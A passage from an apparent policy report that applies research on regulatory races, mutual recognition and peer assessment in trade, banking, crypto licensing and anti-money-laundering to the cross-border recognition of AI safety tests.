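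Costinot shows that standards are too weak under mutual recognition, because each government counts its firm's export profits and ignores the pollution those exports cause abroad. Under national treatment they are too strict, because each government counts the pollution at home and ignores the foreign firm's profits, so testing by the host is also biased. Neither arrangement produces a standard for nearly harmless goods, and both do for very harmful ones. Between these extremes, mutual recognition gives better results for the less harmful goods and national treatment for the more harmful.

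Grossman, McCalman and Staiger (2020) find that mutual recognition can achieve the efficient result when using a product harms nobody but the user, while national treatment does not. The argument for caution about recognising AI tests therefore depends on the harm that a badly tested model does to people other than the customer who chose it.

Costinot also considers pollution that crosses borders. Both biases remain, but a host country that ignores the effect of its rules abroad now has a reason to be too lax, which may partly offset its tendency to be too strict. The EU combines mutual recognition with a floor of "essential requirements" that products must meet in every member state. Costinot expects countries to still have an incentive to be lenient on anything such requirements leave open. For AI, a floor that listed the subjects of a test but did not cover elicitation would leave a lot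 of room for leniency.

### Competing bank regulators

*Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) presents the best-known model of a race in finance, in which independent regulators of linked banking markets set their standards too low. *The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (Bahaj and Malherbe, 2023) explains the mechanism, which involves two countries with one bank each. Both banks lend in both countries, and each follows its home country's capital requirement wherever it lends.

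A capital requirement makes a bank fund a share of its lending with its owners' money, which costs more than deposits. Suppose owners expect a return of 10% and depositors 2%. If the home regulator cuts the requirement from 10% to 8%, the yearly cost of funding a loan of 100 falls from 2.80 to 2.64, and the bank can undercut its rival in both countries. Both regulators are therefore tempted to cut their requirements if they care about their own banks' profits.

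A central regulator would stop this, but Dell'Ariccia and Marquez point out that uniform standards reduce flexibility. An earlier version of their work, *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), concludes that central regulation becomes more attractive as markets grow more integrated, and that countries lose less by giving up their independence when they are similar.

Bahaj and Malherbe change one assumption, making the requirement depend on where the bank makes the loan, as it does under the current international rules. Every bank lending in B has to follow B's requirement, so A cannot help its bank win customers in B by relaxing its own rule. The two countries instead compete for the limited capital that investors will put into banks. A stricter rule can sometimes attract that capital, because less lending makes loans more expensive and investors may then earn more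 on each unit of capital. Regulators acting alone are then likely to raise requirements too far in good times and cut them too far in bad times, rather than lower them steadily. *Cross-border regulatory spillovers and macroprudential policy coordination*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that applying the host's rule to foreign lenders may even do as well as international coordination, if regulators aim only for financial stability and much lending would otherwise escape the rules.

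### When firms prefer a good regulator

A firm may move to a country with lighter rules because the regulator there is more skilled, not because supervision is weak. *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation* (Morrison and White, 2008) models regulators who differ in skill. Skilled regulators can tell sound banks from weak ones when they grant licences, so they can require less capital. In what Morrison and White call cherry-picking, good banks seek licences from a skilled regulator, which leaves the other country with a smaller and worse banking sector.

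A common rule for both countries would prevent cherry-picking, but it would have to suit the less skilled regulator, which would shrink the better regulator's banking sector. When the regulators have similar abilities, this damage is small and the common rule is worth having. When their abilities are very different, Morrison and White find that separate rules do less harm. Similarly, a developer might choose A because A's testers are quick and good, and forcing A to adopt a cumbersome test designed for weaker institutes would be a loss.

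This works only if customers can recognise good supervision and value it. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, use a similar assumption to explain why some countries exceed the international minimum. In their model, borrowers cannot judge a single bank, but they know that high capital standards drive out the weakest banks, and they pay more to borrow from those that remain. Governments that care equally about banks, taxpayers and consumers then set standards higher than is best for all countries together. Haufler and Maier contrast this with earlier work by Hans-Werner Sinn, in which consumers cannot tell good regulation from bad and standards end up too low. Strict AI testing would be more likely to attract customers if the results were published in a form buyers understand, and less likely if they were classified.

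Differences in regulators' aims matter as well as differences in their skill. Cañón Salazar and colleagues find that when one regulator cares far more about growth than the other, the more cautious one gives up the banks that can move, and both choose the rules they would have chosen if no bank could move. Regulators loosen their rules to compete when their aims are closer. The cautious regulator competes less if the other becomes even keener on growth, but both compete harder if the cautious one becomes keener on growth. Pierre-Hugues Verdier thought that mutual recognition would probably work only between countries with similar aims, so the countries most likely to agree to it may also be the most likely to compete by loosening their rules.

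### Large markets that pull standards up

The political scientist David Vogel has argued that trade can also raise standards. Vogel and Kagan illustrate the two possibilities with two American states. A company chartered in any state can do business in all the others, so states relaxed their rules to compete for charter revenue, and Delaware won. This "Delaware effect" resembles A's victory in the contest for ten tests.

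In the "California effect", a large and rich market sets strict rules for the products sold there, and exporters have to comply. Exporters that have paid to change their product would rather make one version than two, and they gain an advantage if their home government imposes the same rule on competitors that haven't adapted. They may then lobby for stricter rules at home, often with environmental groups.

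Vogel's exporters and the banks of Dell'Ariccia and Marquez differ in whose rule decides access to the host's market. The banks operate abroad under their home rule, so a weaker home rule gives them an advantage there, whereas the exporters must meet the host's rule and gain no such advantage. (Morrison and White's result depends on a different assumption, that good banks benefit from having a skilled regulator.) If California accepted every car that any other state had approved, carmakers would no longer need to meet Californian rules and the upward pressure would stop. A host that grants unconditional recognition gives up the power that Vogel's argument relies on, but one that uses equivalence decisions can keep it by insisting that the other country raise its standards first and maintain them.

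The argument also assumes that the largest markets want the strictest rules. Vogel and Kagan, citing the political scientist Miles Kahler, consider this plausible for consumer and environmental protection but not necessarily for finance, where the United States may prefer weaker rules and export those. The saving from making a single product for all markets must also outweigh the cost of meeting the strict rule everywhere. The evidence from the American states is mixed. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California played at best a minor role in other states' spending on pollution control. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, found that states adjusted their enforcement to one another in a way consistent with a race downward.

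Before the EU adopted its AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that companies would make some AI products to EU rules and sell them elsewhere too. They thought this was more likely where the EU market was too big to abandon, where customers would accept a higher price or fewer functions, and where maintaining two versions was expensive, especially if the versions had to diverge early in development. The cost of a second version seems particularly important for safety tests. If a model fails B's strict test and the developer has to retrain it, people in A will probably get the safer model too. But if the developer can pass by adding a filter for customers in B, people in A may keep using the model without it.

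## Evidence that firms seek out weaker supervisors

A race downward requires firms to move towards lighter rules and governments to loosen their rules to attract them. Economists have mostly studied the firms, particularly banks, because banks report where they lend and several worldwide surveys have recorded how strictly each country regulates them. There is good evidence that banks respond to differences in regulation, but much less that governments then lower their standards.

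### Where banks send their money

Houston, Lin and Ma (2011), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked how much banks from 26 countries lent and invested in 120 host countries between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries, they compared the yearly growth in the banks' claims with the rules in both places. They allowed for income, distance, a shared language and any permanent differences between countries.

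Bank lending tended to flow from strict countries to lenient ones. Foreign lending grew by an average of 2.89% a year. Other things being equal, it grew about 2.25 percentage points faster in the host country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities, such as selling insurance or dealing in securities, than in the one with the most. If that gap lasted ten years, the lenient country would end up with about 25% more foreign bank lending. Outflows also grew about 1.3 points faster when the home supervisor's powers were stronger by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries differ), and inflows grew about 1.2 points more slowly when the host supervisor's powers were stronger by the same amount.

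Light rules attracted much more money to countries that were rich or that protected property and creditors well. In one set of estimates, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights was associated with 6% faster growth in inflows, a larger effect than that of any difference in regulation. Banks apparently wanted light rules in places where a court would help them get their money back. An AI developer would probably be just as selective, since a lenient test is of little use if nobody abroad trusts the country that ran it.

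Governments may also have changed their rules because of the flows. To address this, Houston and colleagues used characteristics such as latitude and ethnic diversity, which may have shaped a country's regulation long ago but should not directly affect bank flows today. Their results held up, but they accept that they cannot rule out reverse causation, and latitude is probably related to where banks lend in other ways too.

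Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, examined whether banks' home-country rules affected how much risk they took when lending abroad. They studied 16 countries in central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking system. In the Czech Republic, for example, an Austrian, a Belgian and a French group owned the three dominant banks. Ongena and colleagues could therefore compare towns where the Belgian-owned bank was strong with towns where the Austrian-owned one was, to see whether differences between Belgian and Austrian rules affected Czech borrowers. They used surveys in which 9,617 firms reported whether banks had refused them credit or discouraged them from applying. They treated a firm's lack of an external auditor as a sign of risk.

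Banks that faced tighter limits on their activities at home tended to lend more loosely abroad. An unaudited firm was 6.9% less likely to be refused credit if the local banks' home countries had fairly tight limits (at the 75th percentile of the sample) than if they had fairly loose ones (at the 25th). The home rules made no clear difference for audited firms. In the published version, Ongena and colleagues report a similar but weaker pattern for capital requirements, and stronger effects where home supervision was poor.

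Not every strict rule had this effect. Banks lent more cautiously abroad when their home country kept new competitors out of banking. Ongena and colleagues hypothesize that protected banks earn good profits at home and so have less reason to gamble elsewhere, whereas limits on banks' activities cut those profits. They could not see which bank had turned a firm down, so they inferred it from the branches in the firm's town. Lending to an unaudited firm isn't necessarily reckless, since about half the firms in the sample had no auditor.

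Almost all of these banks operated through subsidiaries, which are separate local companies under the host country's rules, so by law the home country's restrictions should hardly have mattered to a Czech borrower. A host country that keeps its own rules may still be affected by regulation elsewhere.

### British capital rules and foreign branches

A bank can also operate abroad through a branch, which is part of the parent company and mostly follows the home country's rules. London had many foreign subsidiaries and branches. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's regulator, set capital requirements for British banks and foreign banks' subsidiaries, while home authorities set them for foreign branches. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this difference to measure how far foreign branches undid the effects of British rules between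 1998 and 2007.

The British regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank, from 8% to 23% of its risk-weighted assets, and periodically changed it. It based these decisions mainly on the bank's organisation, systems and reporting, and much less on short-term changes in its finances. The changes therefore come closer to an experiment than a comparison between countries does. When the regulator raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, growth in the bank's lending to non-financial businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points.

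Foreign branches replaced about a third of the lost lending. For every 1% by which the regulated banks cut their lending growth, the branches raised theirs by about 3%, but the average branch lent only about a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank. There were 173 branches and 104 regulated banks, so the share replaced was roughly 3 × 1/15 × 173/104, or one third. Aiyar and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because borrowers could also have turned to banks outside Britain or sold bonds.

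The gap between British requirements, which averaged 11%, and those of the branches' home countries, which were typically 8%, was enough for this to happen without any foreign government lowering its standards. The branches were already in London, so they didn't need to move. Relying on home supervisors can therefore weaken a strict host country's rules without a race downward, although in this case the rules kept about two-thirds of their effect.

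Aiyar and colleagues favour reciprocity as a remedy, under which the home authority applies the host's higher requirement to its own banks' lending in the host country. The Basel III international banking standards include this principle for the extra capital that banks must build up during a credit boom. Bahaj and Malherbe assumed such a rule in their model. The equivalent for AI tests would be for country A to run country B's more demanding test on models bound for B.

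### A kinder view of bank takeovers

Banks may look for lighter rules for legitimate reasons. A bank whose home country bans a sound line of business can pursue it by buying a bank elsewhere, and may bring better management with it. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross‐Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border takeovers between 1995 and 2012, along with 7,297 domestic ones for comparison. The cross-border buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than the countries of the banks they bought, which is consistent with escaping rules at home.

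Karolyi and Taboada tested whether the motive was harmful by looking at share prices around the announcement of each deal. The shares of target banks rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country, and so did the combined value of the two banks. If buyers had planned to take reckless risks out of their supervisors' sight, investors ought to have reacted badly. Taboada (2015), in a summary with the same title, adds that buyers from strict countries did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation. They seem to have been driven more by the rules at home than by lax rules in the host country.

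However, share prices are a poor guide to the public's interest, because they can rise either when a bank is better run or when taxpayers will bear the losses if its gambles fail. In an earlier draft, Karolyi and Taboada (2013) therefore also tested whether competing banks became more likely to add to a general banking crisis after such deals, and found no sign that they did. But they also cite a smaller study of 165 takeovers within the EU, by Carbó, Kane and Rodríguez, which concluded that buyers did shift risk onto public safety nets. The favourable reading is plausible for the average takeover, but some takeovers could still be very harmful.

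### Whether governments followed

None of these four studies was designed to test whether countries lowered their standards to attract banks, but Houston and colleagues offer a clue by comparing surveys of regulators over time. Between 1999 and 2006, some countries, including Mexico, Belgium and Romania, eased their restrictions on banks' activities, but most tightened them. Money was flowing to countries with lighter rules in those years, so the pressure on governments to relax these particular rules cannot have been strong enough to cause a general loosening.

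Governments may still have tightened less than they wanted to for fear of losing business, the drag effect that Vogel and Kagan describe. The surveys also recorded rules and formal powers better than how hard supervisors worked. A country could have made its law stricter and quietly stopped enforcing it.

Karolyi and Taboada note that after the 2008 financial crisis, governments around the world overhauled their financial regulation and pushed for stricter capital requirements. This is the opposite of what we would expect in a race downward, although it took an exceptional crisis to make so many governments act together.

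### Icesave and the limits of a passport

In October 2006 Landsbanki, one of Iceland's three big banks, began offering British savers an online account called Icesave with an attractive interest rate, and in May 2008 it launched the account in the Netherlands. Iceland belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to a few neighbouring countries. Landsbanki's Icelandic licence therefore allowed it to take deposits through branches in London and Amsterdam without applying for a British or Dutch licence.

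Iceland's financial supervisor was responsible for judging whether Landsbanki was sound. British and Dutch authorities kept a limited role, mainly checking that the bank's branches in their countries had enough cash on hand. If the bank failed, an Icelandic guarantee fund owed each saver at those branches up to about €20,000, and the British and Dutch schemes covered further amounts.

Both protections failed in October 2008. Iceland's three big banks had grown to many times the size of its economy, and when they could no longer borrow abroad, the Icelandic state was too small to rescue them. An inquiry set up by Iceland's parliament later found that the supervisor had lacked the staff and experience to keep up with the banks. The guarantee fund held a tiny fraction of what it owed. More than 400,000 British and Dutch savers lost access to their money until the British and Dutch governments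 paid them.

The British authorities had seen some of the danger, and during 2008 they pressed Landsbanki to move the accounts into a British subsidiary, which would have had its own capital and British supervision. The bank collapsed before this happened. Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, ran its British savings accounts through a subsidiary. The subsidiary also failed, but the British scheme covered its savers directly, so they didn't have to rely on Iceland's.

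Britain and the Netherlands then asked Iceland to reimburse them for the part its fund should have paid. Icelandic voters rejected two repayment agreements, in 2010 and 2011. The authority that enforces the area's rules took Iceland to the EFTA Court, which hears such cases against Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The court ruled for Iceland on 28 January 2013. It held that the EU directive on deposit guarantees required a country to set up a guarantee scheme, but did not oblige the state itself to pay when a banking crisis on this scale overwhelmed the scheme.

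The court also rejected a complaint of discrimination. Iceland had moved domestic deposits into a new bank, so Icelandic savers kept access to their money while foreign savers did not. The court held that this transfer fell outside the directive's guarantee because it took place before the duty to compensate savers arose. The British and Dutch authorities eventually recovered their main claims from Landsbanki's remaining assets, but this took until 2016, and the passport played no part in the recovery.

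Icesave is weak evidence of a race downward. Landsbanki, which ran it, was an Icelandic bank that hadn't shopped around for a supervisor, and its supervisor seems to have been overwhelmed more than deliberately lax. But the case shows how much a host country relies on the home country when it accepts a bank's passport. Britain and the Netherlands had relied on Iceland's rules, its supervisors' skill and its ability to pay, but had looked closely only at the rules, which Iceland shared with them. The EU has since required the host country's guarantee scheme to pay savers at local branches of foreign banks on behalf of the home scheme, which must supply the money first. A country that accepts foreign AI tests would do well to agree beforehand what the home country owes it if a test was done carelessly.

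### Malta's crypto licences

Since the end of 2024, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has offered a similar passport to companies that trade or hold crypto-assets for customers. The rules are the same throughout the EU, but each company chooses which member state to apply to for its licence. Several large exchanges, including OKX, Crypto.com and Gemini, chose Malta.

In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, published a fast-track review by officials from other countries of how the Malta Financial Services Authority had licensed one such company. According to BusinessNow.mt, the reviewers found that Malta fully met expectations for staffing and resources, largely met them for supervision, and only partially met them for the licensing process, which they thought should have been more thorough. Malta had granted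 the licence while important questions were still open about the company's business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls against money laundering.

Malta's regulator, the MFSA, welcomed the review and emphasised that "overall" it was largely meeting expectations. That summary is generous, because the weak mark was for the step that gives companies access to the whole EU market. The MFSA's other arguments were better. It had supervised crypto companies since 2018 under a Maltese law similar to MiCA, and said this experience had made its licensing efficient. Its head of supervision, Christopher Buttigieg, told BusinessNow.mt that more than 180 companies had initially registered in Malta and only 13 had obtained a licence under the earlier law. The regulator's staff had grown from 230 to 550. He promised to carry out all the recommendations by the end of September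 2025.

Companies may therefore have gone to Malta for its expertise, as good banks do in Morrison and White's model, or because it licensed them before it had finished checking them. Both would appeal to a company in a hurry, and the number of licences does not show which mattered more. Malta's interest in attracting companies is clearer. Buttigieg said that the government had decided in 2017 to make the technology behind crypto-assets another pillar of the economy, and that carrying out the recommendations would make Malta stronger in "attracting companies" as well as in supervision. Regulators rarely describe so openly the mixed motives that can start a race, although a reputation for good supervision may attract companies too.

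Regulation Tomorrow reports that ESMA asked every national regulator then licensing crypto companies, not only Malta's, to pay particular attention to matters such as conflicts of interest, governance and computer systems. ESMA's review covered a single licence, so it cannot show that Malta was laxer than countries that nobody had reviewed.

In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators jointly called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly. The French regulator said it might also try to stop companies licensed in other member states from operating in France. Under MiCA, a host country can act against such a company only if it has clear grounds for suspecting a breach and has first referred them to the home authority. A host that objects only to how quickly the licence was granted therefore has a weak case.

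In December 2025 the European Commission proposed giving ESMA supervision of all companies licensed under MiCA, as part of a larger plan to centralise the supervision of financial markets. The plan needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Malta, Luxembourg and Ireland, which all earn a good deal from hosting financial companies, objected to centralisation. A single supervisor would remove firms' reason to shop between countries for a licence, but its mistakes would apply everywhere.

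The Maltese case is closer than Icesave to the arbitrage that mutual recognition encourages, because companies could choose their supervisor. But neither the review nor the dispute that followed showed that other countries had loosened their own licensing to win companies back. France, Italy and Austria responded by asking for stricter common supervision.

### What has happened in AI

So far, the clearest moves by AI companies have been to delay or withhold products in the EU. Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about four months after the US and Britain. Apple announced its Apple Intelligence features in June 2024, but European iPhones did not get them until the following spring. Meta withheld from the EU some of its 2024 Llama models that could interpret images. The companies blamed uncertainty about European law, chiefly privacy and competition rules, and none cited safety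 tests as the reason.

Apple delayed its European release until it was ready to offer the product under European rules. This is different from regulatory arbitrage in testing, because Apple did not find a more lenient regulator whose approval counted in Europe. Such delays can still put pressure on a government, because its voters and firms see others using a product they cannot have. Threats to leave altogether have been less serious. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but took it back within days.

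There is no well-documented case of a developer moving its safety tests to another country because the evaluators there were more lenient. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer has little to gain from such a move while most government testing is voluntary and passing in one country doesn't give access to the market in another. Even in banking, flows between countries became easy to study only after banks had been lending across borders for decades.

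Some governments have loosened their rules while pointing to foreign competition. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects statements by officials and companies who present regulation as a handicap in a race against China. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument, and the House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law. The paper also describes American pressure on allies to deregulate, which would be a more direct route to lower standards than companies moving between countries.

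The statements are on record, but the effect of competition is harder to judge. Abiri argues that the language of a race also suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who want a simple story, so some of them might have wanted weaker rules anyway. Abiri also doubts that deregulation gives a country much advantage, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead lasts only months, it is not worth giving up safety rules to gain one, though governments could still do so if they believe the lead will last.

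The most important delay in binding rules has been in the EU. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because, it said, the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to cut costs and make European companies more competitive.

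Missing standards would be a good reason for delay even if Europe had no competitors. The appeal to competitiveness fits a race downward much better, and American officials and companies had been urging the EU to soften its digital rules. Because both reasons were given together, it is unclear whether the EU would have kept to its timetable without foreign competition. The postponement also did not change the duties of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who have had to evaluate those models under the AI Act since August 2025. It is therefore evidence of temporarily weaker AI regulation, but not of weaker tests for the models that most concern safety institutes.

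Shopping between test programmes inside the EU is so far only a prediction. The AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new AI systems under an authority's supervision before putting them on the market. The legal scholar Deirdre Ahern warns in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that national sandboxes may interpret the same law differently and that companies may then pick the most convenient one. Some governments hope an early sandbox will attract AI businesses, much as Malta hoped to attract crypto businesses.

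Ahern surveyed the member states' preparations in June 2025, when companies still had few sandboxes to choose from. She also explains why companies might avoid the sandboxes. Taking part is voluntary, the authorities cannot relax the AI Act's rules during a trial, and a company that completes one gains no legal presumption that its system complies. A lenient sandbox is therefore worth much less to a developer than a Maltese licence is to a crypto exchange. It would be worth much more if the other member states had to accept its results.

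## Whether peer assessment keeps countries to a standard

A host country that relies on a foreign supervisor needs to notice when that supervisor's standards slip. Britain and the Netherlands noticed too late with Icesave. Peer assessment could help. Officials from other countries review one country's rules or supervision against a shared standard and publish their findings, so no host has to do all the checking itself. The EU's review of Malta's crypto licensing was a small example. The best-known programmes in finance cover bank rules and money laundering. They differ most in whether assessors look only at a country's written rules or also at its results.

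### How the Basel Committee grades bank rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions to agree minimum standards for internationally active banks. It cannot enforce these standards. Instead, its members have reviewed each other's rules since 2012. The Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure for these reviews.

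A review takes about a year. The country first assesses itself. The Committee's secretariat then assembles a team of experts from other members, led by a senior official. The team compares the country's regulations with the Basel text line by line, with two people on each subject. One flags everything that does not clearly comply, and the other strikes out differences in wording that would have no practical effect. The team questions the country's officials and may meet its banks without the officials present. A separate group of three or four reviewers checks that the proposed grades fit the findings. The whole Committee then approves the report by consensus. The country can comment but takes no part in the decision.

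The team weighs each gap between national rules and the Basel standard by its effect on the figures banks report. For example, a hypothetical bank with capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100 has a capital ratio of 12%. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counting for more.) If national rules ignore risks that would add 5 to those assets under the Basel standard, the ratio under the standard is 12/105, or about 11.4%. The team estimates such differences for a sample of banks that normally holds at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. It must use judgement for gaps it can't quantify, such as weak rules on how banks govern their risk models. It also considers whether a gap that is harmless now could become serious within three years.

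A country is graded compliant if its gaps have no effect on financial stability or on fair competition between countries' banks, largely compliant if the effect is limited, partially non-compliant if it is significant, and non-compliant if it is severe or the country has not adopted the standard. Rules stricter than the standard cannot make up for gaps elsewhere. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade.

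A country can improve its grade by correcting its rules during the review. Corrections count if the country finalises them before a cut-off date, usually about three months before publication, and banks may get up to six more months to comply. The Committee can postpone the cut-off, ordinarily by no more than three months, if that would produce materially better rules.

The assessors do not check whether banks obey the rules or whether supervisors enforce them. The hypothetical country D, with four inspectors for 300 dealers, could therefore earn the top grade. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank examine supervision in a separate programme.

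### The EU's poor grade in 2014

In December 2014 the Basel Committee published its review of the EU's capital rules. It found eight of the 14 components compliant and four largely compliant, according to A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework*. It gave the second-lowest grade, then called "materially non-compliant", to the rules on banks' own models of credit risk, and the lowest to the rules on the risk that the other party to a derivative contract fails to pay. The EU had exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge meant to cover losses when the other party's credit weakens. The EU's overall grade was materially non-compliant, according to Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D300*.

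These gaps were deliberate. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* explains that EU lawmakers had adjusted both sets of rules to favour bank lending to governments, other public bodies and companies. The Committee had also warned them two years earlier, when it reviewed the draft rules and found them materially non-compliant in two crucial respects. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* says the Committee's report touched a raw nerve in Brussels.

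The effect on EU law was modest. The Committee welcomed steps the EU had already taken to gradually limit its special treatment of loans to governments. But the EU kept the derivatives exemption, which is still in the law that brought in most of the final Basel III rules in January 2025. No other member punished European banks for this, which shows that a large market can tolerate a bad grade for a decade if the grade has no further consequences.

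It is also unclear how much the grade revealed about the banks. The rating agency Fitch pointed out that European banks had become notably better capitalised since the financial crisis (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014). A country's banks can become sounder even when its rules are faulty, at least while markets or supervisors demand more than the rules do.

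### How FATF evaluates a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF and its regional partner bodies evaluate about 200 countries and territories and give each one two sets of ratings.

Ratings of technical compliance, which run from compliant to non-compliant, show whether a country has the laws, regulations and legal powers that FATF's 40 recommendations require. Ratings of effectiveness run from high to low and cover 11 outcomes, such as whether courts convict money launderers and whether the authorities can find out who really owns a company. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* puts the burden on the country to demonstrate that it is taking effective action. Under this rule, D could not cite its record of no closures without showing the assessors what it meant.

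The country first sends the assessors its laws, statistics and case examples. The assessors, usually foreign officials with legal, financial and police experience, then spend about two weeks in the country interviewing ministers' staff, prosecutors, banks, casinos and lawyers. They draft a report, and the country and outside reviewers comment on it. FATF's members debate the disputed ratings at a plenary meeting and settle them by consensus.

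A country with very poor ratings may be put on FATF's grey list, its public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, a country could face listing if it was rated low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two rated low, or if it received failing ratings on 20 of the 40 recommendations. It normally had a year to improve before FATF decided whether to list it. A listed country agrees to an action plan, and FATF removes it only after a further visit confirms that the reforms are in place and working. South Africa was on the list from February 2023 to October 2025. FATF keeps a separate blacklist for high-risk countries that fail to cooperate.

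### Having the rule and producing the result

In April 2022, FATF reviewed its own ratings and found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the 40 recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act on them effectively. The gap was especially wide for hidden ownership of companies, where about 52% of countries had the necessary laws but only 9% met the requirements for effectiveness. A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force publishes report on effectiveness* also mentions weak investigation and prosecution, and businesses outside finance that do not understand their risks.

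In spring 2021 a European partner body of FATF found that Malta had fixed nearly all the faults in its laws. In June FATF put Malta on the grey list anyway, because the authorities were not doing enough to keep information on company owners accurate or to pursue tax-related money laundering. Malta left the list a year later.

A country can also keep a good rating after it drops the rule that the rating was based on. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible ratings for transparency about company ownership, in both law and practice. Congress later required companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, and in 2024 FATF raised the legal rating to largely compliant. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from this requirement.

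Effectiveness ratings have their own weakness, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. Assessors have to rely on convictions, confiscations and case files, and a country may have many convictions because its police are good or because it has a lot of crime. The ratings still come closer to what a host country needs. If country A had a law requiring thorough elicitation in every AI test, a review like the Basel Committee's would confirm that the law existed. Country B would want to know whether A's testers had brought out what the models could do, and somebody would have to visit A's institute and read its test records to find out.

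### What a bad result costs

The grey list carries no formal sanctions, but banks abroad may respond by checking payments more closely or dropping customers in the listed country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimated the effect of listing on capital flows using data on 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Badly governed countries are more likely to be listed and would attract less foreign money even if they weren't. To account for this, the paper used double-selection lasso, a machine-learning method that searches a large set of economic and political variables for those that predict capital flows and those that predict listing. It then estimates the effect of listing with both groups held constant.

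They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This appears to mean quarterly GDP, since The Shift News' *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted* converted the result into a sum equal to about 7.6% of Malta's quarterly GDP at the time. Reading the figure as a share of annual GDP would overstate the loss fourfold.

A newer estimate is much smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They used a similar method of choosing variables, but also looked for a sudden break on the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. They deliberately excluded anything banks and investors did in anticipation during the evaluation, so the two papers may disagree less than they appear to. Countries that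 left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, and banks had apparently been slower to rebuild relationships than to end them.

Earlier research that Lagarda and Verastegui review was inconclusive. A study of 38 tax havens found little sign that listing reduced their share of world finance, and a study of 126 countries found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' claims. In monthly data from the payment network SWIFT, however, listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. Annual totals may have been too coarse to reveal the change. Listing probably hurts countries, but how much is uncertain.

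This pain may not produce better supervision. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws that met FATF's standard on terrorist financing, but Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues have argued that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Both could be right, since passing a law is the quickest way to satisfy an assessor. Lagarda and Verastegui measured only the flow of money through formal channels, so they do not claim that listing reduces money laundering.

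The Basel Committee has no comparable list, and the best evidence that its reviews matter is that countries correct their rules while a review is under way. China and Switzerland both amended their rules during their 2013 reviews and received the top grade. Each report lists such corrections in an annex, so they are easy to count. It is harder to know how many a country would have made anyway, and countries probably make the easiest corrections first. The EU kept the derivatives exemption because it wanted it. Peer assessment seems to work well on mistakes and delays, but much less well on deliberate choices by a powerful member.

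### Lenient peers, slow reviews and powerful countries

Assessors may go easy on a country whose officials will one day assess theirs. The Basel Committee tries to prevent this by excluding people with ties to the country and adding a second team of reviewers. The EU's grade suggests that the Committee can be blunt, but Bruegel thought it was milder than expected on the definition of capital. In 2012 the Committee doubted that the capital allowed by the EU's draft was of high enough quality, yet in 2014 it graded the EU's definition of capital largely compliant. In 2025 the Committee renamed the grade "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant" for greater clarity, but the new name rather obscures that the grade still means a country's gaps have a significant impact.

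Banks complain that the Basel Committee's peer reviews are box-ticking. In *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP*, published in the American Bankers Association's journal, Carney (2025) called for reviews that recognise outcomes. The Committee can answer that its assessors must already put substance before wording and grade gaps by their effect on banks' capital. American banks would also benefit if a high total of capital could make up for missing rules, which the Committee does not allow. Still, the complaint is partly fair, because the programme never examines how regulators supervise banks.

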